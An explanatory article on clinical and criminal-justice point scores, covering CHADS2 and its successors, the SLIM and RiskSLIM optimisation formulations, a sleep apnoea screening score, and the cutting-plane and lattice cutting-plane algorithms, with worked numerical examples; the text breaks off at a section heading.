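# RiskSLIM and optimised clinical risk scores as interpretable alternatives to deep networks

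## What a clinical risk score is and how scores were built by hand

A clinical risk score is a small table that assigns points to a few findings about a patient and converts the total into the probability of an event, such as a stroke. A doctor can work one out without a calculator. Most scores in use today were made by expert committees or by rounding the results of statistical models. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) proposed RiskSLIM, a method that uses patient records to search for the best possible set of points within stated limits and can prove that no better set exists. Advocates of such scores offer them as a replacement for deep networks, the large, opaque models used in much of current machine learning.

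CHADS2 is a good score to start from, because its name nearly contains the whole model. It estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart. Congestive heart failure, Hypertension, Age of 75 or over and Diabetes bring one point each. A previous Stroke, or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that clears by itself), brings two. Gage and colleagues (2001), in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke*, followed 1,733 Medicare patients who had left hospital without a prescription for warfarin, an anticoagulant. Over 2,121 patient-years, 94 of them came back with an ischaemic stroke. The rates by score were these:

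| CHADS2 score | Strokes per 100 patient-years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.2–3.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1–5.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 4.6–7.3 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 6.3–11.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8.2–17.5 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 10.5–27.4 |

A 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes, but no heart failure or history of stroke, scores three points. In the table, this corresponds to a yearly stroke risk of 5.9% if she takes nothing to prevent clots. A past transient ischaemic attack would raise her score to five points and her risk to 12.5%. These estimates are uncertain, and the 18.2% risk at the top of the scale has a confidence interval of about 10% to 27%.

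Accounts differ slightly on who chose the points. Ustun and Rudin credit a panel of experts. Gage and colleagues write that they combined two existing schemes, one from the Atrial Fibrillation Investigators and one from the Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation III trial, and they mention no panel in their summary. In both accounts, people set the points and used data from the 1,733 patients only to test the score and fill in its risk table.

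### Stroke scores since CHADS2

Guidelines have since moved to longer scores related to CHADS2. The best known, CHA2DS2-VASc, gives two points instead of one for age 75 and over, and adds a point each for vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex. Its makers also built it by hand, adding and reclassifying risk factors in a British scheme from 2006. They then compared it with other schemes on 1,084 patients from a European survey, as they report in *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke*.

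In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology dropped the point for sex and called the result CHA2DS2-VA. The reasons given in the ESC (2024) guideline are that female sex changes stroke risk only in combination with age, that the item complicates practice, and that it leaves out non-binary and transgender patients. Under the new score, anticoagulants are recommended from two points and considered at one. The woman of 78 now has four. The change has a limited effect on prescribing. American doctors still use CHA2DS2-VASc with a threshold of two for men and three for women, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, and the higher threshold for women cancels their extra point. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review from 2025, notes that the European change rests on expert consensus, and objects that women with the condition have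 a higher risk of stroke than men even after allowance for other risk factors.

American practice relies heavily on these scores. The 2023 guideline bases the decision to give anticoagulants on a yearly risk from a validated score, as Guideline Central's *Management of Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* summarises it. Doctors are expected to document such a score every year under performance measures published in August 2026, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026). The ESC, by contrast, rates the predictive value of stroke scores as generally modest and considers it unclear whether patients benefit when doctors use them to decide who gets treatment. It also acknowledges that risk rises continuously with age, and that the step at 75 is there "for reasons of practicality".

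### From parole boards to intensive care

Ernest Burgess published a point score for prisoners in Illinois in 1928. Each prisoner received between 0 and 21 points for criminal history and personal circumstances, and the total gave the probability of "making good or of failing upon parole" (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022, *FasterRisk*). The Apgar score for newborns dates from 1952. Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, list many later examples: SAPS and APACHE for the risk of death in intensive care, HEART and EDACS for cardiac emergencies, a checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder, and several scores that American courts and parole boards use. They say that scoring systems make up the vast majority of predictive models in medicine and criminal justice, and that none of the listed scores had been optimised for predictive performance on data.

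### The arithmetic behind the points

"Age 75 or over" is a binary feature, which equals 1 when true and 0 when false, so patients aged 40 and 74 both get 0. The points are coefficients, the numbers that multiply the features. In CHADS2, for example, a prior stroke has a coefficient of 2. Statistical models usually also include an intercept, a constant added to everyone's total that sets the risk for a person with no points.

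Something must then convert the total into a probability. RiskSLIM uses the logistic function, the same one that gives logistic regression its name:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the intercept plus the person's points, and e is about 2.718. When s is 0, the probability is 50%. The probability approaches 0 as s falls and 1 as s rises, and it always stays between them.

Rudin and Ustun give a RiskSLIM model that uses the logistic function to estimate the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or later. The predicted risks for scores from −1 to 4 are 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%, which are the values the logistic function gives with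 an intercept of −1. For example, someone released at 22 with six prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has three points. Adding the intercept gives s = 2, so the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88.1%.

Each point in that model multiplies the odds of arrest (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not) by e, or about 2.7. A CHADS2 point has a much smaller effect, which Gage and colleagues found to be a multiplication of the stroke rate by about 1.5. Two scores can therefore both assign ones and twos even though a point represents a very different change in risk in each.

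### Two ways of building a score by hand

Often a panel of clinicians chooses which findings to include and how many points each should get, and the score is checked against data afterwards. Ustun and Rudin list CHADS2 and the National Early Warning Score for hospital patients as scores built this way. A panel can make sure that a score is quick to use and agrees with medical knowledge, but it cannot tell whether different items or point values would have predicted better.

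The other common method starts from logistic regression. The builder picks a manageable set of variables and fits the model by finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. These coefficients are decimals, so the builder multiplies them all by a constant (scaling) and rounds them to whole numbers.

Ustun and Rudin cite the TIMI (Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction) score of 2000, named after a series of trials, as an example. Elliott Antman and colleagues made it for patients with unstable angina or a type of heart attack that lacks the usual sustained rise in one segment of the electrocardiogram. They wanted to predict which patients would die, have a new heart attack or develop severe ischaemia needing urgent treatment within two weeks. They fitted a logistic regression to data from 1,957 patients in one arm of a drug trial and kept the variables that independently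 predicted these events. The American College of Cardiology's *TIMI Risk Score for Unstable Angina/Non-ST-elevation MI* (2010) lists seven, including age over 65, a known narrowing of at least 50% in a coronary artery, and three or more risk factors for heart disease. The others concern recent chest pain, earlier aspirin use, markers of heart damage in the blood, and changes on the electrocardiogram.

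Antman's team then gave each of the seven predictors one point, a crude form of rounding that ignores the differences between their regression coefficients. The score still separates patients well. MSD Manuals' *Risk of Adverse Events at 14 Days in Unstable Angina or NSTEMI* gives an event rate of 4.7% for patients with zero or one point, 13.2% for those with three and 40.9% for those with six or seven.

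Rounding can also do damage, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. Suppose a regression returns the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounded to the nearest whole number, they become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The largest coefficient now counts the same as the third largest. The last three findings drop out, although together they contributed 0.85 in the original model, almost as much as the second finding alone. Doubling the coefficients before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is better, but there is no basis in the procedure for choosing two as the multiplier. Rudin and Ustun regard this as a textbook problem, in which solving an easier problem in decimals and then rounding may give an answer that is poor or breaks the rules it was supposed to obey. They add that government guidance recommended rounding anyway. How much rounding distorts the stated risks has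 to be measured, and the section on calibration covers this.

### Checking how well a score predicts

The usual measure of how well a score ranks patients is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which medical papers often call the c statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. For example, if two patients with strokes scored 4 and 2, and three without strokes scored 3, 1 and 0, there are six ways to pair a patient who had a stroke with one who did not. The patient with the stroke has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance alone gives 0.5. Ties are frequent when scores are small whole numbers, and each usually counts as half a success.

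Gage and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.82 for CHADS2, against 0.68 and 0.74 for the two schemes it was based on. The AUC depends only on how the score ranks patients, so doubling every percentage in the risk table would leave it at 0.82. Calibration, the agreement between the stated risks and the actual rates, is a separate property.

A model usually performs better on the patients used to build it than on new ones. Cross-validation addresses this within a single dataset. Rudin and Ustun use the five-fold version, which would split 1,000 patients into five groups of 200. The computer builds a model on 800 patients, tests it on the other 200, and repeats this until each group has served as the test group once. The average of the five results estimates how well the method would perform on similar patients.

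Cross-validation only tests a model on similar patients, however. If one hospital records diabetes in an unusual way, all five groups share that quirk. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period. The TIMI team tested their score on three further groups. One, of 1,953 patients, came from the other arm of the same trial and differed mainly in the drug they received. The other two, of 1,564 and 1,607 patients, came from a separate trial and provided a harder test, though they still included only people who had enrolled in a drug trial. The CHADS2 points were set before anyone looked at the 1,733 patients, so its AUC of 0.82 was in that sense an external result. Its risk table had no such outside test, because the percentages came from those same patients.

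### Why nobody can read a deep network this way

A deep network repeats the same kind of arithmetic many times. Each unit multiplies its inputs by coefficients, adds up the results and an intercept, and passes the total through a curve, sometimes the logistic function. A risk score is in effect one such unit with small whole-number coefficients. In a network, the units are arranged in layers, each layer passes its outputs to the next, and training adjusts all the coefficients together until the final output fits the data.

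Even a small neural network, with 50 findings about a patient, two layers of 100 units each and one output, has 15,301 coefficients and intercepts. Hypertension has no fixed number of points, because all 100 units in the first layer combine it with the other findings, and the second layer combines the results again. It may raise the predicted risk for one patient and lower it for another. This lets the network capture patterns that a sum of points would miss, but it also means a doctor cannot check the calculation. Rudin and Ustun class neural networks as black boxes, meaning models whose calculations are secret or too complex for a person to follow.

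### When a hand-built score does badly

Hand-built scores are easy to read, but it is hard to tell why one performs poorly. Suppose the staff of an intensive care unit want a score that has at most four inputs and never subtracts points for a known risk factor. They would not use a score that broke these rules, which are called operational constraints. A statistician picks variables, fits a regression, rounds the coefficients, and adjusts a few points until the rules hold. The resulting score has an AUC of 0.70.

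The 0.70 may be the best that four inputs can do, in which case the unit should allow a fifth. Or a much better four-item score may exist that the picking and rounding missed, in which case a fifth input would take up staff time unnecessarily. The unit cannot try every alternative by hand, because 50 candidate features and whole-number points from −5 to 5 give about 2.3 billion different four-item scores, even before anyone chooses an intercept. Ustun and Rudin single out this difficulty in their case against building scores by hand, since a practitioner with a disappointing score cannot tell whether the shortcuts or the constraints are to blame. Finding out requires knowing how well the best score that obeys the constraints performs.

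## The risk score as an optimisation problem

Finding the best score requires a measure of quality and a definition of which scores are acceptable. In an optimisation problem, the objective assigns each score a number to minimise, and the feasible set contains every acceptable score. Ustun and Rudin first applied this approach to scores that give a yes-or-no answer, in a method called SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model). RiskSLIM keeps most of SLIM's parts but measures error differently, so that its scores give probabilities.

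### SLIM counts mistakes

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, code each patient's outcome y as +1 if the condition is present and −1 if it is absent. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the whole list of coefficients, meaning the points for each feature and the intercept. A patient's total s is the intercept plus their points, and the model predicts the condition when s is above zero. SLIM looks for the λ that minimises

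(share of patients with y·s ≤ 0) + C0·‖λ‖0 + ε·‖λ‖1

The first term is the 0–1 loss, the share of patients the model misclassifies. A patient adds nothing to this loss when the total has the same sign as the outcome, which makes y·s positive. A total of exactly zero counts as a mistake whatever the outcome. The second term is C0 times the ℓ0 norm, ‖λ‖0, which counts the non-zero coefficients other than the intercept, so each item in the score adds C0 to the objective.

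The last term adds up the absolute values of the points and multiplies the sum by ε, which is so small that the term only breaks ties. For example, giving two findings one point each makes the same predictions as giving them two points each and doubling the threshold, and this term makes the optimiser choose the smaller points. All coefficients must be whole numbers within set bounds, such as −10 to 10.

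The loss is the share of patients misclassified, so at C0 = 0.01, SLIM drops an item if doing so adds less than one mistake per 100 patients. With N patients and P candidate features, a C0 below 1/(N·P) makes the total penalty for using every feature smaller than the loss from a single mistake, so SLIM never accepts lower training accuracy to shorten the score.

The 0–1 loss ignores how far a total lies from zero. Patients with totals of 1 and 20 are both classified as "yes", so minimising the loss does not require a larger total to mean a higher risk. The advantage is that one unusual patient can add at most one mistake. But SLIM gives no probabilities, and its totals may not rank patients well. It suits a single decision with a fixed cut-off, such as whom to send for a test.

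Counting all mistakes equally also fails when one outcome is much rarer than the other. If 1% of patients have a heart attack, a model that never predicts one is right 99% of the time. SLIM's users can avoid this by weighting false positives and false negatives differently and capping the rate of one of them.

### A screening score for sleep apnoea

In *Clinical Prediction Models for Sleep Apnea*, Ustun, Westover and colleagues (2016) used SLIM to screen for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly narrows or closes during sleep. They used records from 1,922 adults who had spent a night under observation at the Massachusetts General Hospital sleep laboratory between January 2009 and June 2013. Of these, 1,478 (77%) had apnoea and 444 did not, based on the number of breathing disturbances per hour. The team derived 32 yes-or-no features from the medical history and symptoms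 recorded in a questionnaire before the test.

The doctors set three rules. The score could wrongly flag at most 20% of people without apnoea (the false positive rate), it could use at most five features, and it could not contradict medical knowledge, for example by subtracting points for high blood pressure. Within these rules it had to catch as many people with apnoea as possible. The team therefore gave each missed case as much weight as false alarms for all 444 people without apnoea, and left the 20% cap to hold the false alarms down. After an hour of computing, they had this score:

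| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index (BMI) 30 or over | 2 |
| BMI 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The five-item model predicts apnoea if the total exceeds 1. For a man, any one of the other findings is enough. A woman needs at least two of three: age 60 or over, hypertension, and a BMI of at least 40. Both of the developers' papers summarise the rule slightly differently, requiring a woman to have a BMI of 40 plus one of the other two. This is wrong because it leaves out a woman of 65 with hypertension and a BMI of 25, who has 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points and screens positive.

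Ustun and Rudin report that, in ten-fold cross-validation, the score correctly identified 61.4% of the people with apnoea (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 20.9% of those without it (its false positive rate). The false positive rate slightly exceeds the cap because the cap applies only to the training data, where the final model's rate was 19.6%.

They also tried eight other methods. Ridge regression, a form of logistic regression that shrinks coefficients but drops none, caught 66.0% at a similar false positive rate, using 30 variables. Only two of the eight, the lasso and the elastic net, could satisfy all three rules. Both shrink some coefficients to zero, and they caught 29.3% and 44.2% respectively. The elastic net needed hundreds of thousands of training runs with different settings, and 1% of them produced an acceptable model.

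The lasso's sensitivity of 29.3% understates its performance, because the model wrongly flagged only 8.6% of healthy people and could have caught more cases by flagging more people. Still, when both models were limited to five items, SLIM had the higher sensitivity at every false positive rate, and the lasso needed at least eight items to match it. With up to ten items, Ustun, Westover and colleagues report nearly equal results, with a sensitivity of 64.2% and a false positive rate of 23.0% for SLIM, and 63.7% and 22.3% for the lasso. SLIM's advantage in accuracy therefore came from the tight limit on size, though the lasso's points were also decimals such as 0.81 and −0.96.

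All these patients had come to a specialist clinic, most because a doctor suspected apnoea, so the results may not hold for the general public. The score also depends on its 20% cap on the false-positive rate. When the team raised the cap to 40%, the lower BMI cut-off in the best five-item score moved from 30 to 25, and being female subtracted two points instead of six. A clinic that wants a different cap therefore needs a new model, and the team trained a separate one for each of 19 caps.

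### RiskSLIM grades the probabilities

Rudin and Ustun built a SLIM model and a RiskSLIM model from the same records of released prisoners. Each model uses five items, but they share only three. RiskSLIM gave the prisoner released at 22 with six prior arrests an 88.1% risk of a new arrest, which would fall to 73.1% if the prisoner were released at 30 with the same record. SLIM predicts a new arrest in both cases, whereas RiskSLIM's percentages let a parole board choose its own cut-off.

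To get such probabilities, Ustun and Rudin replace the count of mistakes with the logistic loss. RiskSLIM solves this problem:

minimise l(λ) + C0·‖λ‖0, with λ in a chosen set L

l(λ) = (1/n) · Σ ln(1 + e^(−y·s))

Here n is the number of patients, Σ sums over them, and ln is the natural logarithm. As before, y is the patient's outcome, s is their total including the intercept, and ‖λ‖0 counts the items used. The set L contains the permitted coefficients, typically whole numbers from −5 to 5 for the points and a wider range for the intercept, and any further rules shrink it. The ε term is no longer needed because doubling all the points now changes the predicted risks and therefore the loss.

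Each patient's penalty is −ln of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. If the model gives a patient a 90% risk, the penalty is 0.105 if the event occurs and 2.303 if it does not. A 50% prediction is penalised 0.693 either way. Confident mistakes therefore receive large penalties, whereas the 0–1 loss penalises a wrong 51% prediction and a wrong 99% prediction equally.

This loss rewards honest probabilities. If 70% of a group of similar patients have the event, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives them a risk of 70%. Minimising the calibration error directly would not be enough, because a model that assigned everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated and useless for telling patients apart. Minimising the logistic loss also tends to produce a good AUC, though Ustun and Rudin note that the theoretical case for calibration assumes that true risk follows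 the logistic curve. (Another possible objective, net benefit, weighs missed cases against unnecessary treatment and belongs with calibration.)

RiskSLIM minimises the same loss as ordinary logistic regression, but is restricted to models that have whole-number points, use few items and follow the stated rules. The resulting model is already a usable score, so its points don't need rounding.

### Ten patients and one sign

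A tiny example shows how the pieces interact. Ten patients share a sign, and seven of them have the event. In a real model the intercept would absorb a sign that everyone has, but leaving it out keeps the problem to one unknown, the number of points λ. Seven patients then contribute ln(1 + e^(−λ)) each and three contribute ln(1 + e^λ), so

l(λ) = 0.7·ln(1 + e^(−λ)) + 0.3·ln(1 + e^λ)

| Points | Predicted risk | Logistic loss | 0–1 loss |
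|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.613 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.727 | 0.3 |

One point is best. Two points overstate the risk so badly that they do worse than none at all. The 0–1 loss cannot tell one point from two, or from five, since the model says "yes" to all ten patients and is wrong about three in each case. (Its value of 1.0 for zero points follows from SLIM's rule that a total of zero is always a mistake.)

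If decimals were allowed, the best value would be 0.847, which gives a risk of exactly 70% and a loss of 0.611. Restricting the value to whole numbers therefore raises the loss by about 0.002 and changes the stated risk by three percentage points.

With the penalty added, the objective is 0.613 + C0 if the model keeps the sign and 0.693 if it drops it. The best model therefore drops the sign once C0 exceeds the difference, 0.080. In general, C0 is the largest increase in average loss that the user will accept in return for removing one item, measured after any remaining points have adjusted to the removal. A C0 above 0.693 always gives an empty model, because the loss is 0.693 when all coefficients are zero and can never fall below zero.

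### A limit on size instead of a price

Many doctors could say that they will fill in at most four boxes, though few could say how much average logistic loss they would accept for a shorter form. RiskSLIM lets the user set this limit directly as ‖λ‖0 ≤ 4. The user then sets C0 to a tiny value, such as 0.00000001, so that it only favours the shorter model when two models fit practically equally well. Ustun and Rudin prove that a small enough C0 never worsens the fit. They cannot say in advance how small that is for a given dataset, so they use about the smallest value their software can handle reliably.

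Limiting the number of items can also produce models that no value of the penalty C0 would. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.69 with no items, 0.65 with one and 0.50 with two, perhaps because two findings are informative mainly in combination. The one-item model beats the empty one only if C0 is below 0.04, and beats the two-item model only if C0 is above 0.15. No value satisfies both conditions, so the best one-item score can be found by setting a limit of one item but not by varying C0.

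If practical needs do not determine the limit on the number of items, the builder can solve the problem for one item, two items and so on, and compare the results by cross-validation. This takes one run per size. Tuning C0 takes at least as many runs, and the builder does not know beforehand what size each value will produce.

### Writing clinical rules as inequalities

Integer programming software, which optimises over whole numbers, works best with linear conditions, which compare a weighted sum of unknowns with a fixed number. Most operational constraints can be written this way once each feature has a variable α that is 1 if the score uses the feature and 0 if it does not. If a feature's points, λ, must lie between −5 and 5, the condition −5α ≤ λ ≤ 5α forces λ to be 0 when α is 0 and allows any permitted value when α is 1.

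| Rule | Linear condition |
|---|---|
| At most four items | sum of all α ≤ 4 |
| Male or female, but not both | α(male) + α(female) ≤ 1 |
| Male only alongside hypertension or BMI ≥ 30 | α(male) ≤ α(hypertension) + α(BMI ≥ 30) |
| No negative points for hypertension | λ(hypertension) ≥ 0 |
| At most three age cut-offs | sum of α over all the age cut-offs ≤ 3 |

The third condition works because α(male) can be 1 only if at least one switch on the right is also 1. Limits on predicted risk also become linear constraints. A risk of at least 90% requires a total of at least ln 9, or about 2.2. To guarantee this for men with hypertension and no other findings, the intercept and the points for those two items must add up to at least 3, because they are all whole numbers.

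A cap on false positives also needs a 0/1 variable for each patient. SLIM already has one, ψ, which equals 1 when the model misclassifies that patient. The constraint M·ψ ≥ 0.1 − y·s, with M a large enough constant, forces ψ to be 1 whenever y·s is zero or negative. Otherwise ψ can be 0, and minimising the number of mistakes makes it 0. In the apnoea data, the 20% cap means that the ψ values for the 444 people without apnoea can add up to at most 88.

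Fairness limits use the same device. Suppose a score must flag members of group A at no less than 80% of the rate for group B. If it flags 100 of 400 people in B, or 25%, it must flag at least 20% of A. Multiplying by the group sizes gives a linear condition on the numbers flagged, and a second condition with the groups swapped protects B. Ustun and Rudin print the inequality reversed, presumably by mistake, which would require a gap between the groups. Rudin and Ustun describe such limits for SLIM, which already makes yes-or-no predictions. RiskSLIM would first need a fixed cut-off and an extra switch per patient.

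In SLIM, each feature can have its own penalty, C0, which can express a preference between features without imposing a strict rule. If the penalty for a blood test is 0.02 higher than for a question about smoking, the test replaces the question only if it improves accuracy by more than two percentage points. Ustun and Rudin suggest the same adjustment for missing data. A feature that is missing for 10% of patients gets an additional penalty of 0.10, so imputed values count against it.

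Some of what doctors want from a score cannot be written as an inequality constraint. The RiskSLIM paper quotes the developers of EDACS, a score for chest pain, who want a rule to look sensible to its users and write that assessing this "requires judgment rather than statistical methods". A clinician may therefore have to review an optimal score and object to something in it, after which the builder adds a constraint and solves the problem again.

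### Turning a continuous variable into steps

Age and BMI are continuous, but most scores use them only through cut-offs. The builder creates a yes-or-no feature for each candidate cut-off, and the optimiser selects a few of these features and assigns them points. A patient's points for each variable are the sum for the cut-offs they have passed, which gives a step function that is flat between cut-offs and jumps at each one.

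Ustun, Westover and colleagues' ten-item apnoea score has four BMI cut-offs, worth 12, 2, 10 and 4 points:

| BMI | Points from BMI |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0 |
| 25 to under 30 | 12 |
| 30 to under 35 | 14 |
| 35 to under 40 | 24 |
| 40 or over | 28 |

This score predicts apnoea when the total exceeds 29 points. A 45-year-old man gets 16 points for being over the age of 30. If he has none of the other findings, he totals 28 with a BMI of 29.9 and screens negative, but totals 30 with a BMI of 30.0 and screens positive. Yet BMIs of 25.0 and 29.9 receive the same number of points.

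Dividing a continuous variable such as BMI into steps means that the user only has to add points. Because the steps can differ in height, they can also follow a risk that rises quickly, levels off and rises again, whereas a single coefficient for BMI would give every additional unit the same effect. RiskSLIM accepts continuous variables without cut-offs, but the user then has to multiply. Its score for spam e-mail, for example, multiplies the frequency of certain words by their points, which most people could not do in their heads.

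Statisticians commonly object to cut-offs because they discard information. Suppose risk rises evenly from 10% at age 60 to 30% at age 80, and a score has one cut-off at 70. If ages are spread evenly, the average risk is 15% in the younger group and 25% in the older group. The score therefore gives a 69-year-old a risk of 15% and a 71-year-old a risk of 25%, although their true risks are 19% and 21%. Biological risk seldom jumps like this, as the ESC acknowledges about the step at age 75 in stroke scores. Statisticians usually prefer to fit a smooth curve to the continuous variable, which is easy for a computer to evaluate but hard for a person at the bedside.

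The objection is stronger when an algorithm chooses the cut-offs by searching the data. If it tries 100 ages as cut-offs, some will separate the recorded patients well by luck and do worse on new ones. Limiting the number of cut-offs reduces this risk, and cross-validation can detect it if each round repeats the search. The ten-item apnoea score's false positive rate rose modestly, from 19.8% in training to 23.0% in cross-validation, while its sensitivity barely changed. The cut-offs may not be the only cause of the rise.

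The apnoea study cannot show how much the cut-offs themselves reduce accuracy, because every method in the comparison received the same yes-or-no features. Similarly, a proof that a score is optimal covers only the cut-offs the builder supplied. If those are ages 30 and 60, the optimal score may still be worse than one that uses 50.

### What NP-hardness does and does not mean

The risk score problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every instance of it quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also provide a quick way to solve many other problems for which none is known. There is therefore little reason to expect an algorithm that is fast on every dataset, and the running time may grow very rapidly with the number of features.

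But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a particular hospital's data may be much easier to solve. Ustun and Rudin tested RiskSLIM on data from 8,124 mushrooms, some of them poisonous, with 113 yes-or-no features. They allowed at most five items, with points from −5 to 5, which gives about 14 trillion possible five-item scores even before choosing an intercept. RiskSLIM found the best score and proved it was optimal within 20 minutes, without trying them all.

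The number of candidates is also a poor guide to difficulty. The spam dataset has only 57 features and 4,601 e-mails, but after 20 minutes the solver still had a gap of 27.8% between the best score it had found and the best it could not yet rule out. The classes in the mushroom dataset are easy to tell apart, while the continuous word frequencies in the spam dataset make that problem harder. The spam score may still be optimal, since a solver can find the best solution long before it proves that nothing better exists.

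## Finding the best score and proving it is the best

To prove that a score is the best, a solver compares the loss of the best score it has found with a lower bound, a value that no permitted score's loss can fall below. The optimality gap is the difference between the two, divided by the loss of the best score found. For example, if that loss is 0.50 and the lower bound is 0.45, the gap is 10%, so any better score could reduce the loss by at most a tenth. A gap of zero proves that no permitted score has a lower loss, and this proof is called a certificate of optimality.

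The lower bound is usually harder to obtain than a good solution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about choosing the best few variables for a regression, where heuristics quickly find good solutions but only a solver's bound can certify how close they are to the best.

### Touching the loss with straight lines

The logistic loss is convex, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped, so a straight line that touches it at one point lies on or below it everywhere else. This line, or flat surface when there are several features, is called a cutting plane, or cut. Computing a cut requires only the loss and its slope at that point. The slope for each item is the average over all patients of (predicted risk − outcome) × feature value, where the outcome is 1 or 0.

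Of the ten patients who share a sign, seven have the event. With zero points, the predicted risk is 50%, the loss is 0.693 and the slope is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the cut at zero is 0.693 − 0.2λ. With five points, the predicted risk is 99.3%, the loss is 1.507 and the slope is 0.293, so the cut is 0.040 + 0.293λ. The true loss is never below the higher of these two lines. The highest line at each value of λ forms part of an envelope that approximates the loss from below, and linear methods can minimise this envelope.

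The ordinary cutting-plane algorithm, which Ustun and Rudin call CPA, finds the whole-number score where the envelope is lowest. The envelope's height there is a lower bound. CPA then calculates the true loss of that score, adds a cut at that point and repeats until the gap closes. For the ten patients, with points from −5 to 5 and no penalty for using the sign, it proceeds like this:

| Round | Points tried | Lower bound | True loss | Best loss so far | Gap |
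|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.507 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.493 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 19.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0% |

The lower bound starts at zero because the loss cannot be negative. After three cuts, the envelope is above 0.613 at every whole number except 1, so one point is the best choice. CPA calculated the true loss for only three of the eleven possible values.

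CPA uses the patient records only when it computes a cut. Doubling the number of patients doubles the work per cut but doesn't change the size of the problem of minimising the envelope. In Ustun and Rudin's tests on artificial data with ten features, the running time grew in proportion to the number of samples, from 1,000 to 10 million.

### Why the ordinary algorithm stalls

Minimising the envelope only requires comparing eleven numbers when there is one unknown, but with 20 features it is an integer program. CPA has to solve a new one in every round, and each cut makes the next one harder. Cutting planes work well elsewhere in machine learning because most models allow decimal coefficients, which make the envelope easy to minimise.

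Ustun and Rudin ran CPA on an artificial dataset with 50,000 samples and 20 features, allowing −10 to 10 points per feature. The first iterations were quick because the envelope was crude. The time per iteration then rose exponentially, and CPA stalled on iteration 86 until it reached the six-hour limit. Its best score was still poor because it came from approximating a function of 20 variables with only 85 flat pieces.

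CPA's lower bound can be false if the solver returns only a roughly optimal answer in a round. Suppose that in round 3 above the solver had stopped early and returned two points instead of one. CPA would have recorded the envelope's height at two points, 0.627, as the lower bound, although one point has a true loss of 0.613. It would have reported a gap of 9.6% for the score with zero points, when the real gap is 11.5%. A user who accepted any gap under 10% would have ended up with that empty score.

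Solvers that handle the curved loss directly did no better. The team tried three algorithms in Knitro, a commercial package, and they worked well only when there were few features or few samples. The algorithms repeatedly used the patient data during the search, which slowed them down.

### The lattice cutting plane algorithm

Ustun and Rudin's solution is the lattice cutting plane algorithm, or LCPA, which adds cuts in the course of a single search. The search uses branch and bound, a standard method that divides the possible scores into regions and discards regions that cannot contain the best one. Within a region, LCPA temporarily allows decimals. Minimising the envelope then becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The decimals include all the whole-number scores in the region, so the minimum is a valid lower bound for them. LCPA repeats these steps:

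1. Pick a region and minimise the envelope over it, with decimals allowed.
2. If the minimum is no lower than the best true loss found so far, or if the region contains no permitted score, discard the region.
3. If the answer contains a fraction, split the region. A coefficient of 1.32, for example, leads to one region where it is at most 1 and another where it is at least 2.
4. If the answer is all whole numbers, calculate its true loss, keep it if it is the best so far, add a cut there and solve the region again.

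The lower bound for the whole problem is the smallest bound among the remaining regions. (The paper's pseudocode stores the height of the envelope in step 4 instead of the true loss, which would end the search too early. The accompanying text has the correct rule.)

For the ten patients, suppose LCPA already has the cuts at 0 and 5. The lowest true loss so far is 0.693, for 0 points.

| Region | Lowest point of the envelope | Lower bound | Next step |
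|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 1.32 | 0.428 | Split at 1 and 2 |
| −5 to 1 | 1 | 0.493 | Whole number with true loss 0.613; add a cut at 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.644 | Discard |
| −5 to 1, again | 0.48 | 0.597 | Split at 0 and 1 |
| −5 to 0 | 0 | 0.693 | Discard |
| 1 only | 1 | 0.613 | Optimal |

Cuts alone could not have finished this search. With decimals allowed, the lowest true loss is 0.611, at 0.847 points, so no number of cuts can raise the lower bound for the full range above 0.611. Only splitting the range can close the remaining 0.4% gap.

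LCPA avoids stalling because it can add a cut without first solving a whole integer program. On the instance where CPA stalled, LCPA took 9 minutes and 4,655 cuts to find a score within 10% of the optimal value. It found the optimum after 234 minutes and 11,665 cuts but had not yet proved that it was optimal, and it spent the rest of the six hours narrowing the optimality gap.

In theory, LCPA always finishes because the number of possible scores is finite. But in the worst case it needs one cut per score, and 20 features with 21 possible point values each give about 10^26 scores.

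### Techniques that speed up the search

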